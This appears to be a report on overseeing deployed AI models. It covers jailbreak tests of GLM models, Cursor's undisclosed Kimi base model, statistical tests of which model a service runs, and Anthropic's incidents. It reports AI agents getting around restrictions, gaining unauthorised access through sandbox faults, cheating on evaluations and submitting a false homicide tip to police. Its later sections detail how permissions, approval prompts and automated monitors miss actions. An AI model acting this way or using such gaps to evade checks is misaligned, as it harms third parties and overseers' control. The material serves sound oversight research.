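GLM-5.2 did clearly better than DeepSeek. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and used the best of 31 public attacks for each situation. In a second test, a program developed new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

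Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is more capable. CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in an assessment published on 17 September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers the same evaluation. Irregular's findings may matter more to an employer than the jailbreaks, since most employees aren't trying to build weapons but do expect an agent to follow instructions.

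These comparisons can't show that low prices make models less safe, because the models differ in other ways too. The cheap ones are Chinese and open-weight, while the expensive ones are mostly American and closed. CAISI also tested the closed models with their providers' extra filters but tested GLM-5.2 without any. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 also gets it without those filters, though it could add its own. None of the results in the table cover the Nvidia, Meta and Google models that AT&T uses.

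CAISI is not a neutral party in the competition with China either. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". In August 2026, Congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had no permanent leadership and had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A company that wants to know how a new model behaves in Chinese may now have to run its own tests.

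### Why most buyers stayed with closed models

AT&T, Uber and Pinterest are not typical. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. (Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a difference of about eight times.) Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Nagle and Yue estimated that better choices of model could save buyers worldwide about $25 billion a year.

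OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on such services, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try open models, so the preference for closed ones may be stronger elsewhere. Nagle attributes this preference partly to misconceptions, such as the fear that using an open model makes private data public. But he accepts that switching can be expensive for a company that has built its software around one model, and the $25 billion estimate doesn't account for those costs. The estimate also relies on average benchmark scores and user ratings to compare models, which can miss rare failures. A buyer who worries about one failure in every 1,000 tasks therefore has a reason to pay more, though few buyers have measured whether the expensive model fails less often.

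Price also seems to have little effect on how much a model is used. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would get 3% to 5% more use. But the study compared different models, and expensive models may be popular because they are better, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper and nothing else changed.

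More recent spending data show a modest shift towards open-weight models. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI, found that in July 2026, 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that offer open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this hadn't yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Many customers were saving money without leaving those companies. Anthropic's most expensive model at the time, Fable 5, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from it. Switching from an expensive closed model to a cheaper one from the same developer raises the same testing problem, and buyers may be less likely to notice it because the brand hasn't changed.

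### What a company can do with open weights

Open-weight models have two advantages for oversight. A company that downloads one has white-box access, so it can train a probe on the model's activations to detect harmful requests, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemma 2. It can also keep the same weights indefinitely, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it.

To benefit fully, the company has to run the model itself. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that its results might differ from those obtained through companies that host the model. It used a version with lower-precision weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong.

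Keeping a model unchanged also makes the 23,500 tasks easier to collect. An application that handles 2,000 requests a month can supply them through a year of ordinary use if someone records the serious failures. If the company replaces the model every few weeks to save money, it never collects enough requests from any one version.

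## Cursor's Composer 2: not knowing which model is running

Test results help a company only if it knows which model produced them. On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user found Kimi's name in Cursor's network traffic, and Cursor confirmed the connection. Most deployers can't count on such a leak, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of the model it is supposed to run.

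### How a user found the name

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It had more than a million daily users in March 2026 and depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools. Its own model cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's best, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Score on Cursor's own benchmark |
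|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 / $2.50 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | 58.2 |

According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn set up a proxy, a program that passes on a computer's network requests and lets the user read them. One request from Cursor contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Composer 2's predecessor had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again, so the discovery probably depended on an oversight. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot's staff with finding the connection.

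Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. As a result, he said, the two models score differently on benchmarks. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time.

The share of computing power doesn't show how much of the original model's behaviour remains. Three months of training on code might greatly change how a model writes programs but barely affect how it answers a question about politics. Sanger had also told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code. That can be true only of Cursor's part of the training, because K2.5 is a general model that also handles images and video.

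Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on K2.5. By then, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company had published a paper on its training method but had not published the additional training data, and it was training new models from scratch.

### Why the origin matters to a deployer

A deployer who knows the base model knows which earlier tests to look up. CAISI found a political slant in the Chinese answers of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. Composer 2 may not share that slant, but the finding gives customers a reason to test in Chinese as well as English. If someone publishes a jailbreak for K2.5, customers also have a reason to try it on Composer 2. Without knowing the base model, they would have to rediscover each flaw themselves.

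Some companies also restrict whose models they use. AT&T doesn't use Moonshot's, for example. A company with the same policy could have broken it just by leaving Composer 2 switched on, and would have had nothing to tell a customer or regulator who asked. (Using Moonshot's weights doesn't in itself send anyone's code to Moonshot, since the weights run on whichever computers the host chooses.)

K2.5's licence permits commercial use, but VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at launch. Moonshot responded supportively and said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The dispute ended there, but a customer who doesn't know about a licence can't check whether its vendor complies with it.

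### Comparing two sets of answers

A deployer who can't read the traffic can still study the model's answers. One answer is not enough, because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so its answers to the same question vary. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers at once.

1. The tester chooses some prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
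2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model, such as downloaded weights, and ten from the service.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. The tester works out how large a difference chance alone would produce, and flags the service if the measured difference is larger.

The simplest useful measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

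$$k(y, y') = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the bracketed term is 1 if the tokens at position $i$ match and 0 if they don't. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, combines three averages:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

$\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two different reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average similarity between two different answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between a reference answer and one from the service. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

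Suppose the reference answers are "the red car" and "the red bus", while the service returns "a red car" and "a red van". Within each set, the answers match in two of three positions. The four pairs across the sets match in two, one, one and one positions, which averages 5/12. The statistic is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{5}{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With only four answers, a value of 0.5 could easily be luck. To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues draw both sets from the reference model, calculate the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of those values are at least as large as the one for the service, they conclude that the service is running something different. A tester who can't collect that many reference answers can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two sets and recalculate.

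The researchers first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They quantized some models, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely, and added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text of others. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting such a change, though it did poorly at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap of one model for another except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where its success rate was about 75%.

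### What the test found in commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers had a reliable reference for comparison. They used a stricter threshold of 1%, ran each test ten times, and flagged a service only if it failed at least half of the runs. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

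| Company | Llama services tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Eleven of the 31 services differed from the published weights. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test, but the company did not see the work before publication.

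If a test fails, the deployer learns that published results for the model may not apply to the service, and can ask the provider why the test failed. The test doesn't identify the cause. The provider might have quantized the weights, made a software error or deliberately changed how the model picks tokens. A failure also doesn't mean that the answers are worse, since larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in coding accuracy.

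Passing is weaker evidence, especially if the provider substitutes another model only some of the time. Suppose a service sends a share $\varepsilon$ of its requests to a cheaper model $R$ and the rest to the promised model $P$. The distance shrinks with the square of that share:

$$\text{MMD}\bigl(P,\; (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R\bigr) = \varepsilon^2 \, \text{MMD}(P, R)$$

If the service diverts 10% of requests, only 1% of the distance remains, and a few hundred answers probably won't be enough to detect the diversion. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model, just as the discriminatory credit models behaved well on artificial applications.

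Model Equality Testing wouldn't have revealed on its own which model Composer 2 was built on. Gao and colleagues could often detect retraining after 42 small steps, so a comparison with K2.5 would almost certainly have shown a difference, but so would a comparison with any unrelated model. A customer would need to know which model Composer 2 was closest to. The same statistic can help with that, because models from one family usually produce similar text, but Cursor's extensive retraining might have hidden the resemblance.

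### Resold access to closed models

Outsiders can't download a closed model, so they have to compare against the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. These resellers usually charge less than the developer and often serve customers in places where the developer doesn't sell. The researchers identified 17 of these services, which had been used in 187 academic papers, and examined three popular ones in detail.

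A fingerprinting method sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Of 24 models on sale, 11 failed this check and another three gave answers suspiciously far from the official ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through each reseller.

Zhang and colleagues caution that poor answers can come from an unstable service, and that even a fingerprint matching another model is only probable evidence of a swap. The three resellers may not be typical of the other 14, let alone of authorised hosts. But a customer would have little recourse, because nobody could verify who ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services have since closed.

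Stronger guarantees need the provider's help. In principle, a provider can attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image network, and a language model makes a prediction for every token. A provider could also use secure hardware that attests to the software it is running, an approach Cai and colleagues have evaluated for providers that host open models.

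### When the developer doesn't notice either

Even an honest developer can fail to notice that its service has changed. In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults and says that the company never lowers quality because of demand.

| Fault | Began | Known share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
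| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Very unlikely tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Not given | 2 September |
| A bug in the software that prepares code for the chips sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Not given | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

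Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It fixed the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. By then, about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September.

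Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad answer. The results were also noisy. If the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests and lowered the success rate on affected tasks from 90% to 70%, the overall rate would fall to 89.84%. Detecting that drop would take about 555,000 tasks on each version, by the formula used earlier to compare two models. Model Equality Testing would do no better, because less than a ten-thousandth of the distance it measures would remain.

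At the peak of 16%, about 1,600 tasks would have been enough, but only if Anthropic had run them on its live servers during that hour. It has since said it will test its production systems continuously and use evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

Other causes had less to do with statistics. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change that day in how the company spread requests over its servers. The missing-token bug had a longer history. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

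An auditor who checked Claude's weights would not have found the cause of the stray characters or the missing tokens, because both faults were in the software that turns the model's probabilities into text. Knowing which model is running is therefore necessary but not sufficient to know how the service will behave.

### When the provider retires a model

Providers also replace models openly, by withdrawing old ones. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and retired it in July 2025. OpenAI removed its preview of GPT-4.5 from its developer service less than five months after launch. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

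Sixty days is a short time to test a replacement. An application with 2,000 requests a month would handle only about 4,000 in that period, far too few to detect a doubling of rare failures. After the old model is retired, a customer who suspects that the new one behaves differently can compare it only with saved answers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, knew which model it was using but feared that the supplier might change it. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful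 purpose, and Anthropic refused.

On 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an internal memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

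A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority read the law as covering any manipulation that denies the customer a function, even if the motives are good. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

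Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Hospitals have the same update problem with diagnostic tools, except that here the customer distrusts the supplier. The department could freeze a version and test each new one before installing it, but a refusal that occurs only in rare missions would be hard to find in testing. An open-weight model would let the department keep a copy and do its own training, though it would still depend on someone else for a better base model.

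The reasoning applies equally to any other developer that keeps training its models. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deceptive acts such as sabotage, not contractors that openly enforce limits on their products. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Her distinction matters for oversight generally because a customer who has read a restriction in a contract can plan around it or buy something else, which Cursor's customers could not do with a base model they had never heard of.

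In August, a federal court in California set aside a separate designation made under a law that defines risk more narrowly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

Removing Claude took longer than the 180 days ordered, which ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven, the data-analysis system that Palantir runs for the military, had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". By early October the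 department had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Officials call the result a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Both men have an interest in the switch looking easy. An anonymous official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

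## Anthropic's agents on live websites: permissions, logs and human review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites without Anthropic's knowledge at the time. Some of the websites were run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic knew which models were running and kept transcripts of their work, but there were far more transcripts than people could read.

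### The false murder tip

On 18 July, in an automated exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and adding that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the perpetrator. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) notes that Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

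Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably count a false murder tip as destructive, but the model had to make that judgement itself.

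CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the delay as two months, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notification. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to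 Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met representatives of Anthropic.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It considers them much less serious than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That assessment seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but only because the tip ended up as spam. A tip that reached detectives could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The other cases are harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

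In most of the cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and got around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The murder tip was different because Claude ran into no restriction. More obedience would reduce persistence, but Claude needed a better rule or better judgement to handle the tip. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company found the cases in a review that began in July. It acknowledged that its alignment training, which teaches a model to act as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

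Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The drawback is that tests on imitation websites are less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests. The suspension also applies only to evaluations, although Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the unintended actions occurred in internal use as well as in tests.

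### Where software can stop an agent

A language model relies on ordinary software to submit a form. The model writes a command, such as "fill in this field" or "press this button", and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next command. This gives the people in charge several places to intervene.

| Measure | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
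| Permissions | Software refuses any command outside set limits, such as a refund above £500 | A permitted command can do harm |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | The agent works on a machine with no route to outside systems | Someone may set it up incorrectly |
| Approval prompt | The agent waits until a person agrees | The person may agree without looking closely |
| Log | Software records every command and result | The harm has already happened when someone reads it |
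| Automated monitor | A program or second model checks commands before or after they run | It misses some bad actions and flags harmless ones |

Permissions are the most dependable of these measures because they don't rely on the model to follow instructions. An agent without a password for the payment system can't make a payment, however it interprets its instructions. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was a much weaker safeguard because it was an instruction to the model.

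It is hard to decide which requests an agent should be allowed to send. Browsers use GET requests mainly to fetch pages and POST requests mainly to send data, such as a completed form. A program that blocked every POST request would probably have stopped the murder tip. But many websites also use POST for searches and filters, so the agent would have failed at many harmless tasks. Some sites also change data in response to GET requests, which this block would miss. A stricter rule would let the agent send forms only to approved websites, but an exercise on randomly selected pages can't have a list of approved sites.

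A working sandbox avoids the problem by keeping the agent away from real websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the sandbox failed. An outside partner had built a set of cybersecurity evaluations and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake left the machines connected to the open internet, and Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. Anthropic later searched recent internal evaluations for similar faults. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external systems. The search did find several configuration mistakes that models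 had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Logs made it possible to reconstruct all of these events, but only after someone knew where to look. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three of the four incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

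Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe. At two minutes per transcript, reading the whole collection would have taken about 8,000 people working full-time for a year, or 16 million hours. Even the 9.2 million selected would have taken about 150 people a year. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to have one copy of Claude check the work of others, and if Claude doesn't recognise a type of misbehaviour, both the copy doing the work and the copy checking it could miss it.

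Monitors that act in real time can prevent harm as well as record it. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier addresses the four cybersecurity incidents well, but it would probably not have stopped the murder tip, because the July exercise deliberately gave Claude access to live websites.

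### How often people say yes

By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it changes files or runs most commands, so a person can stop an action before it takes effect. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these prompts and stop paying close attention after approving many of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve, which an employer could estimate by planting a few fake harmful requests.

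Many users eventually stop answering permission prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. This may be sensible for code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but a user can't take back a form after the agent submits it.

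Experiments in other fields show that people can miss a machine's mistakes even when it is their job to catch them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The students with the aid also tended to follow its wrong instructions, even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and the EU's AI Act also addresses it.

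Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
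| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A person who saw the request to send false tips to the police would very likely have refused it, because that is an easier judgement than reading a mammogram. But nearly a third of the suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, whereas someone who supervises an agent may see hundreds of good requests before a bad one. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in images of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

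One remedy is to ask people for permission less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing Claude Code had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox and needs a person's approval only to act outside it. Fewer prompts leave people more time to review each one, though bad requests remain rare.

### The work of 125 reviewers

Engineers at Uber run more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, according to Axios. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each task, the work would take

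$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 2 \text{ minutes}}{60} = 1{,}000 \text{ hours a day}$$

which is a full day's work for 125 people. Two minutes is also optimistic. A session at Uber's 400,000-token limit contains around 300,000 words, and a person who reads 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to get through it. In two minutes a reviewer can check the result and perhaps a summary, but not how the agent got there.

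The sum shows how quickly a separate human check becomes unaffordable. Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and the late summer of 2026, and the number of reviewers would have to grow at the same rate. The sum doesn't show how many people Uber would have to hire, because its engineers presumably look at much of this work anyway.

Reviewing a random sample takes less time. A 1% sample would be 300 tasks and ten hours of work a day. If one task in 1,000 went seriously wrong, there would be about 30 failures a day, but on roughly three days out of four the sample would contain none of them. Over a few months the sample would give a decent estimate of the failure rate, but reviewers would never see 99% of the failures.

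Another option is to review only irreversible actions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its developer service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each of Uber's tasks involved 20 actions and the same share applied, reviewers would have 4,800 actions to check a day, which is work for 20 people. This uses people's time much better, but it relies on software to recognise which actions are irreversible, and submitting an anonymous web form looks like a minor action.

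### What automated monitors cost and miss

A language model can read the transcripts of all 30,000 tasks. If an average transcript has 50,000 tokens and the monitoring model charges $1 per million, this costs about $1,500 a day, or $7,500 with a model at $5 per million. At $40 an hour, 1,000 hours of human review would cost $40,000. The transcript length and the wage are assumptions, but human review would still cost more if either were considerably different.

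Designers can lower the cost further by running a cheap check first. In 2025 Anthropic published a pair of classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A January 2026 version first runs a simple probe on the model's activations and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. It added about 1% to the running cost and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests. These systems check for forbidden subjects, which is easier than deciding whether an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted.

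Anthropic has also published error rates for that harder task. In March 2026 it let Claude Code users replace most approval prompts with a classifier. A quick first stage flags doubtful commands, and a second stage reasons about them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or reasoning, so the agent can't use those to persuade it to approve a command. This also means the classifier lacks the evidence that chain-of-thought monitors depend on. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to stop and ask a person. Without that limit, a persistent agent could keep trying variations until the classifier approved one.

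| What Anthropic tested | Number of cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from real use | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real commands that had gone beyond what the user allowed | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

The 17% figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic chose these cases from actions that people had already noticed, so the classifier may do worse on unnoticed ones. The classifier is still a clear improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all the checks, but it may be worse for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

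Estimating what these rates would mean at Uber's scale also requires the number of bad actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers were each found in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures include only what the monitors caught, so the true rates could be higher.

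If Uber's agents took 600,000 actions a day and 0.01% of them circumvented a restriction, the classifier would stop about 50 of those 60 actions and miss about ten. It would also block about 2,400 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real, a lower share than for the sepsis alerts at Michigan. Reviewing every alarm for two minutes would take ten people, far fewer than 125, but they would have to stay alert through roughly 49 false alarms for each true one, the kind of search at which Wolfe's volunteers did badly.

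### What practitioners told NIST

Anthropic can assign more engineers to this work than most organisations that deploy agents. After the cybersecurity incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

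NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025. The participants included specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, among them model developers, deployers, computing providers and independent evaluators. The researchers began with 23 papers and found the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme.

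The study, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, lists six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its effects on society. A monitor built for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes is for security monitoring and wouldn't show that an agent had become worse at answering customers.

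Five obstacles affect all six kinds of monitoring.

- Organisations lack trusted methods and tools. Best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology are still at an early stage.
- They can't see enough of the system. Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents.
- The technology changes quickly, so a method may be out of date soon after someone has validated it.
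- Incentives and culture inside organisations can work against monitoring.
- Monitoring takes resources, and participants described difficulties with scaling up systems rapidly and hiring people who understand AI.

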